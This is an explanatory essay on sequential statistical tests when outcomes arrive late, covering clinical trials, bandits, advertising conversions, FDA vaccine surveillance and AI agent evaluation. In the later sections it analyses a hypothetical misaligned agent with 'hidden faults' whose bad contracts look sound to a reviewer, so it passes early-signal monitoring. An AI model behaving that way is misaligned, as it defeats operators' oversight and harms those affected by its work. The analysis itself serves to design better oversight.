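Compared with the fixed-sample trial, pausing enrolment needs 38 fewer patients and finishes about two weeks sooner, while continuing needs nine fewer patients and finishes about six months sooner. The sequential trial reaches 1.9 analyses on average, so pausing adds 0.9 delays to its duration. It needs 5.9 months less enrolment than the fixed-sample trial, so it finishes sooner even with pausing if the delay is less than about 6.5 months. With a 12-month delay, the average duration is 38 months with pausing, 27 with continuing and 33 for the fixed-sample trial.

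Hampson and Jennison's design doesn't allow enrolment to restart after a pause, and they mention the logistical problems of halting and restarting it. Schüürhuis and colleagues describe a newer design that can reopen enrolment, with boundaries that depend on how likely the pending outcomes are to confirm a success. An agent's operator can usually restart launches far more easily than a hospital can restart enrolment, so pausing deserves more attention in agent tests than it has received in trials.

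### Applying the results to agents

For an agent test with at most N episodes, the delay ratio r is λd/N, where λ is the number of episodes launched per day and d is the delay in days. With N = 101 and a 90-day delay, r is 0.25 at one launch every 3.6 days, 0.89 at one a day, and 8.9 at ten a day. Hampson and Jennison calculate sample sizes for r up to about 0.5, and Mukherjee and colleagues do so for r up to 1.

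Once r exceeds 1, the operator has launched every planned episode before the first outcome arrives, so stopping early cannot save any launches. The sequential test may use more episodes than a fixed-sample test because its maximum sample size is larger. Stopping early can still save days, but only a few when the launch rate is high.

Detecting a smaller difference takes more episodes, which brings r back down. With the running example's error rates, a fixed-sample test needs about 2,070 episodes to distinguish a 12% rate of bad outcomes from a 10% rate. Hampson and Jennison allow 10% more for a sequential design, which makes the maximum about 2,280. At ten launches a day, that takes 228 days, and r is about 0.4. By their figures, their best design with three analyses would save roughly 8.5% of the fixed sample, or about 175 episodes.

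These trial calculations also treat patients as independent, whereas an agent's episodes may share conditions. Such dependence makes late outcomes a weaker check on an alarm. In the earlier example with 45 pending episodes, an intraclass correlation of 0.05 among them would reduce their effective number to 14. The pending episodes may also have run in the same bad market as the episodes that triggered the alarm, in which case their outcomes could make a false alarm look correct.

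A randomised trial is partly protected against this because it enrols patients for both treatments during the same period, so conditions that affect both groups equally cancel out in the comparison. The agent test compares one agent with a fixed rate of 10%, so these conditions do not cancel out. An operator could launch a trusted reference agent alongside the one under test and compare their outcomes, but would then have to estimate both rates. Distinguishing 10% from 20% would take about 433 episodes, split equally between the two agents, instead of 101.

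## Running systems in which outcomes arrive at irregular times

In most of the calculations so far, every outcome arrives a fixed time after launch, and the operator learns good and bad results equally fast. Real outcomes are less regular. A flawed supply contract may come to light within a week, when a supplier complains, or only at the quarterly audit. A sound contract produces no such event, so until the audit finds nothing wrong, the operator cannot distinguish it from a flawed contract whose problem has not yet surfaced.

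### How silence misleads

Suppose the operator compares two policies, or sets of instructions for the agent. Policy A leads to a bad outcome in 20% of episodes, and the damage shows after 80 days. Policy B leads to one in 10% of episodes, and the damage shows after 20 days. The operator launches 100 episodes under each policy on the same day. Forty days later, ten of B's episodes have shown damage and none of A's have, so A appears harmless even though it leads to bad outcomes twice as often.

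The mistake lasts longer if the operator launches episodes steadily. With one episode a day under each policy, A has the lower share of known bad outcomes until day 140, when each policy has 12 bad outcomes in 140 launches. A's share stays low because its recent episodes count as launches before any bad outcomes have had time to appear.

Leaving out the silent episodes causes the opposite error, because a bad outcome is known as soon as it surfaces, while a good one can't be confirmed until no more damage can appear. On day 40, the only certain results under B are its ten bad outcomes, so B would appear to fail every time.

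Most of the bandit guarantees described earlier don't cover this case, because they assume that delays are unrelated to outcomes. Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Delay as Payoff in MAB* that when the two are related, the results that have arrived are a biased selection. They report that the best earlier guarantee for this general case adds a regret term that grows with the longest possible delay.

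### Counting only closed windows

One remedy is to choose an observation window, such as 90 days, and score each episode only when its window has closed. Episodes with no reported problems by then count as good, and the test works exactly as it did with a fixed lag.

The rule has to apply to bad outcomes too. Suppose an aligned agent's bad outcomes surface evenly over the 90 days. On day 100, the windows of ten episodes have closed, and on average one of those episodes has ended badly. Four or five bad outcomes have also surfaced among the 90 younger episodes. An operator who adds those to the ten closed episodes, but leaves out the younger episodes with no bad outcome so far, would estimate a bad-outcome rate of about 38% instead of 10%.

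The operator can use a shorter window by counting only the bad outcomes that surface within it. With a 45-day window and the same even spread, the test has to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%. By Wald's approximation, that takes about 115 episodes for a misaligned agent instead of 54. The test then takes 160 days instead of 144 at one launch a day, but about 57 days instead of 95 at ten a day. However, an agent whose damage always appears after day 45 would pass.

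### Partial credit for quiet episodes

The operator can also use every episode at its current age. Let F(a) be the share of bad outcomes that surface within a days of launch. If an agent's rate of bad outcomes is p, an episode is still quiet at age a with probability 1 − p·F(a). With p₁ = 0.20 for a misaligned agent and p₀ = 0.10 for an aligned one, a quiet episode therefore contributes

ln[(1 − p₁·F(a)) / (1 − p₀·F(a))]

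to the SPRT's running total. The contribution grows as the episode ages:

| Share of bad outcomes that surface by this age, F | Contribution of a quiet episode |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.026 |
| 0.50 | −0.054 |
| 0.75 | −0.085 |
| 1 | −0.118 |

If F is the same for both kinds of agent, a bad outcome adds the usual 0.693 regardless of the episode's age when it appears. The operator also removes the credit that the episode earned before then. The total is still the logarithm of a likelihood ratio for everything observed so far, so the SPRT's boundaries still apply even if the operator checks the total every day.

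Partial credit can save a lot of time. The next table assumes that bad outcomes surface evenly over 90 days and that the agent is misaligned. The dates in the last column are rough because they show when the average total reaches 2.38, the average value at which the SPRT stops.

| Launches a day | Closed 90-day windows | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 144 | day 101 |
| 10 | day 95 | day 33 |
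| 100 | day 90.5 | day 10 |

The 90-day minimum no longer applies when some bad outcomes surface early. Raising the launch rate from ten episodes a day to 100 then brings the decision forward by about three weeks, but the operator will have launched roughly 1,000 episodes by that point instead of 330.

This method depends on an accurate F. Suppose the operator launches 50 episodes at once and assumes that bad outcomes arrive evenly over time, but a misaligned agent's bad outcomes don't appear until day 60 or later. Every episode is quiet at first, so the credit accumulates and the total falls below −2.25 on day 38. The operator then clears the agent about three weeks before its first bad outcome could have appeared.

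In that case the credit has the wrong sign. An aligned agent whose bad outcomes follow the even spread would have a 5% chance of showing one by day 45, while this misaligned agent has no chance of doing so. A quiet episode at that age should therefore add ln(1/0.95), or 0.051, to the total instead of subtracting 0.054. To calculate this, the operator would need a separate F for misaligned agents, and past records may contain few or no such agents.

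The opposite error, assuming that bad outcomes arrive later than they do, causes false alarms. If an aligned agent's bad outcomes all surface within five days but the operator assumes they are spread evenly over 90, a batch of 50 episodes will show about five bad outcomes by day 5. The episodes without bad outcomes will have barely lowered the total by then, so it will be about 3.2 and the test will classify the agent as misaligned. The closed-window rule avoids both errors as long as the window is long enough.

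A missing outcome is easier to interpret when the delay itself is the quantity being measured, for example when the operator wants disputes with suppliers settled quickly. Schlisselberg and colleagues study this version of the bandit problem. A dispute that has lasted 40 days will take at least 40 days in total, so the learner can use the elapsed time without assuming any F. Suppose three options always take 20, 60 and 80 days. If shorter is better, the first results appear on day 20 and the learner can soon drop the other two options. If longer is better, the options that take 60 and 80 days look identical until day 60. The added regret therefore depends on the shortest average delay when shorter is better, and on the second-longest average delay when longer is better.

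### Advertising conversions

Online advertisers have dealt with delayed outcomes for years. They want to know how often a click on an advertisement leads to a *conversion*, such as a purchase, but a user who has not bought anything yet may still do so. Testers of AI agents face the same problem, except that the event they are waiting for is bad instead of good.

The lags vary widely. In data from Criteo, an advertising company, about 30% of conversions happen within an hour of the click. Su, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese retailer JD.com, describe delays from seconds to weeks. Advertisers commonly use closed windows, which range from two hours to 90 days according to *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021). They also choose whether to count one conversion per click, as a ride-sharing app might for a customer's first ride, or every conversion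 within the window. Similarly, when one contract turns out to have three flaws, an agent's operator can count them as one outcome or three.

Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), which reports conversions up to a month after a user sees an advertisement, introduced an early form of partial credit. His model combines the probability p that a user converts at all with an exponential distribution for the delay. If the average delay is m days, a click is still quiet after a days with probability

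1 − p·(1 − e^(−a/m)).

The part in brackets is F(a), so this is the same expression as in the agent test. For example, suppose 20% of users convert, after ten days on average. A user who has not converted after ten days still has about an 8% chance of converting. Counting such users as failures would make the advertisement look less effective than it is.

Later work kept this idea but changed how the estimates are made. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) corrected for training data that label pending conversions as failures. In *Display advertising*, Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) looked for an estimator fast enough for very large data sets. They started from two existing approaches, one that predicts only whether a click has converted and one that models conversions and delays together.

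An advertiser can estimate F from a steady supply of completed clicks. But a test of a misaligned agent that ends after 54 outcomes contains about 11 bad ones, too few to show whether its bad outcomes surface later than an aligned agent's. The operator would have to take F from other agents' records and assume that it applies to this one.

### Vaccine safety with late records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has monitored influenza vaccines since 2008 with the Updating SPRT, a version of Wald's test designed for data that arrive late. The FDA uses it to look for an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease that causes weakness and paralysis. The records come from Medicare, the public health insurance programme that covers most older Americans. The disease may take weeks to develop after vaccination, and the hospital's insurance claim then takes more time to reach the database.

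Analysts compare the number of recorded cases with the number they would expect from earlier seasons, so they have to reduce the expected number for both delays. Yih (2013), in *Developing Methods for Timely and Frequent Data Accrual in Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, gives an example for Mini-Sentinel, another FDA surveillance programme:

1. Historical data predict ten cases in the six weeks after vaccination.
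2. Only two of the six weeks have passed, which leaves 10 × 1/3 = 3.3 expected cases.
3. A quarter of cases appear in inpatient records, which are 5% complete, and three quarters in emergency department records, which are 60% complete. That leaves 3.3 × (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60) = 1.5 expected cases.

Three recorded cases are twice the adjusted figure, but they would look reassuring against the original figure of ten. Without the adjustment, a dangerous vaccine would look safe early in the season, when a warning could protect the most people.

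Burwen, Sandhu and colleagues (2012), in *Surveillance for Guillain-Barré syndrome after influenza vaccination among the Medicare population, 2009-2010*, adjusted for late claims in data on 14.0 million seasonal and 3.3 million H1N1 vaccinations. The adjustment lowered the alarm limit early in the season. The observed rate stayed below the limit in all 26 interim tests.

The following four seasons produced one signal, in 2010–11. *Near real-time surveillance for Guillain-Barré syndrome after influenza vaccination* (2017) describes a schedule of 20 weekly tests, five extra tests and a final one. The overall false alarm rate of 5% was divided equally among them, or about 0.2% each. At the end of the season, the estimated risk was 1.25 times the normal level, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.63. The estimate was 1.98 times in an analysis that allowed for wrong diagnosis codes. The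 same vaccine showed no increased risk the next season, so it remains unclear whether the early signal was a real effect.

The Updating SPRT relies on delays from earlier years. *Robustness properties of a sequential test for vaccine safety* (Franks, Sandhu and colleagues, 2014) simulated what happens when those delays change. False alarms become more common if real delays are shorter than the test assumes, as in the five-day example above, and alarms become rarer if delays are longer. The typical time to an alarm changed more than the overall chance of detecting a dangerous vaccine, which hardly fell.

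That result is less reassuring for agents, because a misaligned agent's damage may take longer to surface than an aligned agent's, and the operator may then mistake the delay for good behaviour. With vaccines, a hospital files its claim in much the same way whether or not the vaccine caused the illness, so an error in the assumed reporting delay affects safe and dangerous vaccines alike.

Leite (2018) reviewed 31 vaccine surveillance systems and found that some postpone the analysis until the data are more complete, while others adjust for what is missing. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American healthcare organisations, used both approaches during the 2009–10 season. In *Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data*, Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues (2011) describe one analysis that scaled down the expected number of cases to allow for the incomplete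 data. Another compared a risk period after each vaccination with a later control period, and counted a case only once the corresponding week of both periods had passed.

The same network raised an alarm in December 2018 about a high-dose influenza vaccine. Perez-Vilar, Hu and colleagues, in *Guillain-Barré Syndrome After High-Dose Influenza Vaccine Administration in the United States*, report five cases in the first 42 days after vaccination and none in the next 42. The test statistic was 3.47, just above its limit of 3.39. The comparison with historical rates raised no alarm, with six cases observed and 3.89 expected. By April there were nine possible cases, but doctors' notes confirmed only two, one in each period. The alarm had depended on early records that were mostly wrong, and adjusting for delay cannot correct such errors.

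Perez-Vilar and colleagues then checked the alarm in the much larger Medicare database, using a form of the closed-window rule. They included people vaccinated by November 9 and claims received by March 15. These cutoffs captured about 84% of the season's high-dose vaccinations and gave a 96% chance that any case in the control period was already on record. An earlier cutoff for vaccinations would have made the records more complete but the estimate less precise.

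The estimated odds of the disease in days 8 to 21 after vaccination were 1.85 times those in the control period (95% interval 0.99 to 3.44). Repeating the analysis with six more months of claims, up to late September, gave an estimate of 1.64 (0.92 to 2.91), which barely changed the conclusion.

Using very recent data also takes work. Yih writes that Mini-Sentinel's newest data were typically six to nine months old and that fresher files could save about five to eight months. *Prospective influenza vaccine safety surveillance using fresh data* describes ten such analyses in the 2013–14 season, most of them within six weeks of the last medical visit in the data. But records change between updates, and in one organisation's data three of 60 recorded seizure cases later disappeared. Yih advises analysts to freeze the results of earlier tests. She considers fresh data necessary for influenza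 vaccines but probably not worth the effort for routine monitoring.

### Monitoring by calendar date

Partial credit assumes that earlier episodes predict later ones. In *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, Lindon and Kallus (2026) reject that assumption for many online experiments because users and conditions change during the experiment. Their method compares two randomly assigned treatments without predicting any pending outcome.

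The estimates show how much each treatment would have produced by a given calendar date if every participant so far had received it. A participant with no event by that date counts as zero. In the example of policies A and B, suppose the operator assigns 200 episodes at random, half to each policy. Because each policy runs on only half the episodes, each observed bad outcome counts twice. On day 40, the estimates are zero bad outcomes for A and 20 for B. On day 80, they are 40 for A and 20 for B. Both pairs of estimates are correct for their dates, but only the day-40 pair would mislead an operator who treated it as final.

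The operator will want to look at these estimates repeatedly, which calls for intervals that are simultaneously valid at all dates. Statisticians call such a series a *confidence sequence*. They usually construct one from a *martingale*, a running quantity whose expected next change is zero, given everything known so far. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are an example. The record of what is known at each moment, which grows with time, is called the *filtration*.

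The difficulty comes from the random assignment. Suppose an episode would end badly on day 20 under B and on day 80 under A. If it is assigned to B, the estimate for B counts two bad outcomes on day 20 instead of one, an error of +1. On day 80, the estimate for A misses a bad outcome, an error of −1. Assigning the episode to A reverses both signs. The error in the difference, A minus B, is therefore −1 on day 20 and −2 on day 80 if the episode goes to B, or +1 and then +2 if it goes to A. Anyone who knows the error on day 20 can predict how it will change, so it does not behave like winnings in a fair game.

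Lindon and Kallus prove that this problem is general. For any martingale that starts at zero, the covariance between its values at two dates equals its variance at the earlier date. The error in the estimated treatment effect usually violates this rule, so it is not a martingale under any filtration, and changing what is recorded, or when, cannot solve the problem.

The error for a single treatment can be a martingale if the filtration reveals each participant's assignment at the time the event would occur under that treatment. If it reveals the assignment when the participant enters, the direction of the later error is already known. The error may also change before the assignment is on record if the assignment is revealed only once an event is observed. The correct filtration includes event times that the operator can't fully observe, because each participant receives only one treatment,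 but the operator can still calculate the interval from the observed data.

Lindon and Kallus construct one confidence sequence for each treatment and combine them. To have 95% confidence in the difference between treatments, they calculate each sequence at 97.5% and add the two margins of error. With equal assignment, the combined margin is, in the long run, no wider than a benchmark based on the usual upper bound for the variance, and about 29% narrower if nearly all the variation comes from one treatment.

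A simulation tested the method on 500 participants who entered at different times. The new treatment produced earlier but smaller rewards, and 35% of participants would never produce one under it, compared with 20% under the old treatment. The new treatment looked better at first but worse later. Across 200 random assignments, the method's intervals contained the true values at every date in 96.0% of runs for the old treatment, 97.0% for the new one and 99.0% for the difference. The first two figures are slightly below the intended 97.5%, but 200 runs are too few to distinguish such small shortfalls from chance. Ordinary confidence intervals, which are valid only for a single look at the data, missed the true value at several dates in the run shown.

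The method was also applied to a real software release, in which devices received either the old or the new version at random. A program that fails to release memory may crash within minutes on one device and after hours on another. The intervals showed an increase in crashes under the new version almost immediately, which is useful because engineers need to withdraw a bad release quickly.

Lindon and Kallus warn against using the method to stop early and declare a winner. The better treatment may depend on how long the experimenter waits, and an early choice requires strong assumptions about what happens later. They expect many experimenters to keep monitoring until every participant has completed a preset observation window. For policies A and B, that window would have to be at least 80 days.

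## Experiments that act on early signals

If no bad outcome surfaces before day 90, the operator cannot reach a decision before then with any of the methods described so far, however fast they launch episodes. An early signal can allow an earlier decision, but the operator then has to infer the outcomes from the signal, and the accuracy of that inference depends on how well the signal predicts them.

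### When a signal can replace an outcome

Suppose a reviewer reads each supply contract on the day the agent signs it and flags the ones that look risky. In past records, 55% of flagged episodes and 5% of unflagged ones ended badly. If the reviewer flags a share f of an agent's episodes, the agent's rate of bad outcomes should be

0.55f + 0.05(1 − f).

This is 10% when f is 10%, and 20% when f is 30%. The operator can therefore run the SPRT on flags, with rates of 10% and 30%, instead of on outcomes. The test on flags needs about 16 episodes for a misaligned agent, by Wald's approximation. The test on outcomes needs more, 54, because luck after the signing adds noise to the outcomes but not to the flags. At ten launches a day, the test on flags ends within two days, compared with 95 days for the test on outcomes.

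This shortcut works only if flagged episodes have the same chance of ending badly under every agent or policy the operator compares, and the same is true of unflagged episodes. A correlation between flags and outcomes is not enough. A measure that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, give the example of cholesterol as a surrogate for heart disease. A drug that lowered cholesterol but harmed the heart in some other way would break the condition, and it would look successful in a trial that measured only cholesterol.

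### Charging batteries and tuning a solver

The racing method of Grover and colleagues, which drops inferior options during the experiment, can also use measurements from trials that are still running. Suppose an option has nine finished trials and a tenth in progress. The experimenter averages the nine results and a prediction of the tenth. This average has a margin of error equal to the margin for ten finished trials plus one tenth of the prediction's margin. If the interval from the nine finished trials is narrower, the experimenter uses it instead, so a predictor known to be poor doesn't widen the interval.

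That version assumes the predictions are right on average. Grover and colleagues also allow each option's predictions to be off by an unknown constant. The experimenter estimates this bias by comparing the option's earlier predictions with its finished results, which requires at least one finished trial.

Grover and colleagues tested the method on two problems. The first was to find which of 40 fast-charging policies gives a lithium-ion battery the longest life. A trial lasts until the cell has lost a fifth of its capacity through repeated charging and discharging. They took the lifetimes from a simulator instead of testing real cells, assumed that an early predictor of lifetime existed, and varied how noisy it was.

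The second problem was to choose among 32 settings of CPLEX, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems. The test problems came from planning a wildlife corridor for grizzly bears, and each trial ran one setting on one problem for up to ten seconds. While it runs, CPLEX reports the best solution found so far and an upper limit on how good any solution could be. Grover and colleagues used 500 problems to fit a linear model that predicts the final result from these two numbers, and tested the method on the rest.

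The next table shows the average reduction in the time needed to identify the best option, compared with waiting for every trial to finish.

| Problem | One trial at a time | Ten trials in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 15.6% | 20.7% |
| Solver tuning | 80.8% | 87.6% |

Grover and colleagues don't isolate the cause of this difference, but the quality of the early data probably explains much of it. The final result of a solver run must lie between the two reported numbers, and the gap between them shrinks as the run continues, leaving little uncertainty about the result. The battery predictor gave no guaranteed range for the final result. With a reliable predictor, the saving reached 35%, and it fell as the noise increased.

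The savings also depend on the number of trials per option. At best, early data make an unfinished trial as informative as a finished one, which helps much more with an option's first trial than with its tenth. A saving of 80% therefore suggests that the method ruled out most solver settings during their first few trials. In simulations where the options' average results fell within a fixed range, savings reached 25% for single trials and 40% for parallel ones when there were few options. Savings shrank as more options were added, because their averages were closer together and the method needed many finished trials to separate them.

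Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, ran a laboratory search among 224 fast-charging protocols for those that give batteries long lives. They predicted each cell's lifetime early in its test and used the results so far to choose what to test next. According to Stanford University, they tested 48 cells in parallel. They identified long-life protocols in 16 days and estimate that an exhaustive search without early prediction would have taken more than 500 days. Stanford puts the figure at 560 days, which makes their search 35 times faster.

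Early prediction accounts for only part of the time saved, because an adaptive search also skips protocols that an exhaustive search would test. Attia and colleagues validated the accuracy of their approach after the search, so the 16 days include choosing the protocols but not confirming the result.

### Podcasts that listeners return to

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that listeners will keep coming back to. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023), a paper on this work, measured success by the number of days on which a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. A new show therefore has no complete results for about two months.

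The podcast recommendation method first uses data from 200 shows released in late 2021 to estimate how often listeners usually return on each day and how strongly activity on one day predicts activity on later days. For a new show, the model uses these patterns to estimate average listener activity over two months from the first days of data, with a measure of uncertainty. The estimate improves daily, and a Thompson sampling rule uses it to choose which shows to recommend.

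With enough listeners, eight days of activity data would explain half of the variation between shows, and a month would explain 95%. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their model, early data multiply the regret bound for a learner who waits for complete results by the fraction of the standard deviation left unexplained. Before any complete results arrive, explaining 50% of the variance multiplies the bound by √0.50, or 0.71, and explaining 95% multiplies it by √0.05, or 0.22. If the early data carry no information, regret stays high for the first 60 days, however many listeners the system serves.

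McDonald and colleagues compared four versions of the method by replaying the listening records of 200 shows released in early 2022:

- The delayed version waited for complete results and chose blindly for the first two months.
- The day-two version only checked whether a listener returned on the day after discovering a show. It did about as well as the full method for the first month, but then stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that were not the best.
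- The progressive version used every day of activity as it arrived.
- The oracle version received the complete results immediately, which is impossible in practice. The progressive version came close to it.

In the day-two version, the signal ranks the options wrongly. More listeners make the estimates of day-two returns more precise but don't correct the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the progressive version starting from an uninformative guess instead of the patterns from older shows. It then did about as badly as the delayed version. The early data were useful only because data from past shows had been used to learn what early activity predicts.

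Spotify then tested the predictive model for two months by randomly assigning hundreds of millions of users to one of two rankings of new podcasts. One ranking used only data from listeners who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and the other also used incomplete histories. Neither ranking deliberately explored as a bandit method does, so the test measures the value of the early data, not of the bandit rule.

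For recently released shows, the ranking with early data led to almost 30% more discoveries per recommendation displayed. Listening days over the full 60 days, also per recommendation displayed, rose by more than 50%. Across all shows, listening days rose by 7% while discoveries fell slightly. This is strong evidence for the method because Spotify chose the recommendations using early data but judged them by the actual 60-day results.

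### Sharper interim analyses without a surrogate

The podcast model can evaluate a new show before any of its listeners complete the 60 days, because it uses the relation between early and late activity in other shows. Hampson and Jennison describe a more cautious use of early data for clinical trials. They fit a joint model of a short-term and a long-term measurement, and estimate the average of each separately for each treatment. When the trial ends and every patient has a long-term result, the short-term measurements do not affect the estimate.

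At an interim analysis, the short-term measurements correct for chance variation in the group of patients with complete results. Suppose an operator launches one episode a day. On day 140, the outcomes of 50 episodes are known and 90 are pending, and the reviewer has checked all 140. If the 50 completed episodes average more flags than the full 140, they were probably an unlucky group, so the model lowers its estimate of the rate of bad outcomes.

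Let n₂ be the number of complete results, n₁ the number with only the early measurement, and τ the correlation between the two measurements. The early data multiply the information at the interim analysis by

1 / (1 − τ² × n₁/(n₁ + n₂)).

For an aligned agent in the flag example, the correlation is 0.5 and the factor is 1.19, so 90 reviews are worth only about ten more outcomes. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be worth about 54.

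Hampson and Jennison apply the method to a trial of a treatment to prevent bone fractures. The outcome is whether a patient has a fracture within five years, and researchers also measure bone density after one year. With recruitment lasting up to ten years and five analyses, a sequential design without the density data would enrol, on average, 93.5% as many patients as a fixed-sample trial. Using the density data lowers this to 90.4% if the correlation between density and fracture is −0.7, and to 85.9% if it is −0.9.

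In this model, the early measurement doesn't have to be a surrogate for the late outcome. If a treatment looks good after one year and bad after five, the model's estimates will reflect both results, because it takes the five-year average from patients who have completed five years. A wrong value for the correlation makes the interim estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that patients who joined early and late are alike. However, the model can't estimate the late outcome until some late outcomes have been observed. The bias correction of Grover and colleagues has the same limitation, since it needs a finished trial of each option.

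The tutorial *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential Trials for Repeated Measurements* applies the same principle to outcomes measured several times. The early measurements raise the trial's power. It also adds a nonbinding futility rule, which lets researchers continue a trial despite a discouraging interim result.

### An agent that scores well and ends badly

To decide before day 90, the operator has to trust that flags relate to outcomes for the agent under test as they did in past episodes. This may not be true of a misaligned agent. The next table compares three agents over 100 episodes. Flags relate to outcomes in the same way for the agent with visible faults as for an aligned agent, but the agent with hidden faults writes bad contracts that look sound to the reviewer.

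| Per 100 episodes | Aligned | Visible faults | Hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged episodes | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Bad outcomes | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Bad outcomes among flagged episodes | 5.5 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Bad outcomes among unflagged episodes | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.5 |

The SPRT on flags can't distinguish the agent with hidden faults from an aligned one. It clears each of them 95% of the time, so its miss rate for the faulty agent is 95% instead of the intended 10%. At ten launches a day, it usually clears the faulty agent within two days.

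The operator can't learn this from records of aligned agents. In those records, 5% of unflagged episodes end badly, and more records would only make that estimate more precise. The figure is 16% for the agent with hidden faults, but the records would be the same whatever that figure was. The podcast method has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues assume that new shows come from the same distribution as old ones, and they note that they have no guarantee of when past data will give an accurate starting point. Spotify's results suggest that the assumption held well enough for podcasts.

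There is less reason to expect it to hold for agents. Training agents on the reviewer's scores, or keeping only those that score well, favours any agent with few flags, whether its contracts are sound or its faults are hard to see. The operator could deliberately build misaligned agents to learn how their flags relate to their outcomes, but would have to assume that the agent under test behaves like them.

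An operator can check the relation directly by waiting for the agent's own outcomes. An SPRT that compares rates of 5% and 16% among unflagged episodes needs about 28 outcomes, or about 31 launches, to detect the agent with hidden faults. At ten launches a day, it finishes on about day 93. The ordinary test on outcomes takes 95 days, so checking the signal before trusting it saves only about two days.

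### Letting early signals stop but not clear

One reply to this argument is that testers can still use early signals to decide when to stop an agent, as long as they rely only on late outcomes to clear one. Stopping an aligned agent by mistake wastes some time, but that is less serious than clearing a misaligned one, which lets it go on causing harm.

The operator can build this rule by dividing the 5% false alarm rate equally between two tests. The test on flags has only an upper boundary, at ln(1/0.025) = 3.69, so it can raise an alarm but never clear the agent. The test on outcomes has both boundaries, with the upper one raised from 2.89 to ln(0.90/0.025) = 3.58. Wald's approximation gives the average time to detect each kind of misaligned agent:

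| Launches a day | Outcomes only, either agent | Both tests, visible faults | Both tests, hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 144 | day 24 | day 158 |
| 10 | day 95 | day 2 | day 97 |

The rule detects visible faults much sooner, but it detects hidden ones two days later at the higher launch rate and two weeks later at the lower one. This trade-off is worthwhile unless the operator expects nearly every misaligned agent to have hidden faults.

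At ten launches a day, the operator launches about 970 episodes before outcomes reveal that the agent has hidden faults, and about 190 of those episodes end badly. Early signals do not reduce this number. A low flag rate in the first weeks is therefore no reason to launch faster, and the operator should choose the launch rate as if the signal did not exist.

The operator can also use flags to stop individual episodes, for example by cancelling a risky contract before it takes effect. If cancelling prevents the damage, this avoids 16.5 of the 20 bad outcomes per hundred episodes when the agent's faults are visible, but only 5.5 when they are hidden.

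Halting flagged episodes also removes the outcomes that were meant to decide the test. Among the episodes that continue, an aligned agent and an agent with visible faults both have bad outcomes 5% of the time. An operator who applied the usual test of 10% against 20% to these episodes would probably clear both agents. The operator has to use 5% as the standard for unflagged episodes and test the flag rate separately.

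Together, the two checks make it harder for a misaligned agent to pass. Suppose 20% of its episodes end badly and the reviewer flags only 10% of its episodes. Even if all the flagged episodes would have ended badly, at least 11% of the unflagged ones must also end badly. That is more than twice the rate for an aligned agent, but the operator still has to wait 90 days to see it.

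## Tests and incident records of AI agents

Researchers have begun to run sequential tests on AI agents, mostly with tasks that a tester can score as soon as the agent finishes. These experiments measure how many runs, steps or tokens stopping early can save. Evidence about delayed outcomes comes mainly from forecasting benchmarks, whose organisers wait weeks or years for answers.

### Stopping early when outcomes are immediate

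AgentAssay is a software framework for checking whether an agent has become worse after a change to its model, instructions or tools. Bhardwaj reports that a fixed-sample test needs 109 trials to detect a fall in pass rate from 90% to 80%, as in the running example. The SPRT needs an average of 52 trials if the agent is unchanged (52% fewer) and 34 if it has become worse (69% fewer).

Bhardwaj calculated these figures instead of measuring them, and they don't match the formulas in the same paper. With these inputs, the fixed-sample formula gives about 190 trials, because it uses a two-sided test and doubles the variance as if comparing two samples. The SPRT formulas give about 54 trials whether or not the agent has become worse, as in the running example. This is a saving of about half compared with 109 trials.

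Bhardwaj also ran agents on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, in 7,605 trials across five models, which cost $227 in total. In the tests for a fall in the pass rate, every agent passed every trial, so the SPRT always reached its lower boundary after 22 trials instead of 100, a reduction of 78%. That figure applies to an agent that never fails, and the experiment provides no evidence about how often or how quickly the SPRT detects a bad one. Bhardwaj plans further experiments with faults introduced on purpose.

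The same experiment included "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise how an agent worked, including its token use and the structure of its steps. Tests on these fingerprints reportedly had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour. All the agents still passed, so an operator who treated every such change as an alarm would have stopped agents with perfect results.

AgentAssay counts trials, tokens and dollars. An average trial took between 0.6 and 13 seconds, depending on the model, and the tester could score it immediately. If each outcome took 90 days to arrive and the tester launched ten trials a day, cutting a test from 100 trials to 22 would shorten it from about 100 days to 92.

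A sequential test can also run inside a single episode. Some developers use a verifier, a second model that scores each step of an agent's work. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use these scores to predict whether the episode will end in a wrong answer:

1. They collect finished episodes with known results and divide them into two sets.
2. With one set, they train a classifier for each step to estimate a likelihood ratio, as in the SPRT, for a failing episode against a successful one. The ratio covers the whole sequence of scores at once because the scores within an episode depend on each other.
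3. With the other set, they record the highest ratio that each successful episode reached. They choose a threshold that only a limited share of successful episodes would ever cross.
4. In a new episode, they stop the agent as soon as the ratio crosses the threshold.

A false alarm here means stopping an episode that would have succeeded. Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on three agents and six datasets, three of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three of other questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). On HotpotQA, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, the method caught 78% of failing episodes and stopped 31% of successful ones. With the verifier's raw scores instead, 84% of failing episodes were caught, but 60% of successful ones were stopped.

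On MATH, stopping early with this method used 84% of the usual tokens, but the agent answered 49% of the problems correctly instead of 57%. Three simpler ways of using the verifier's scores needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

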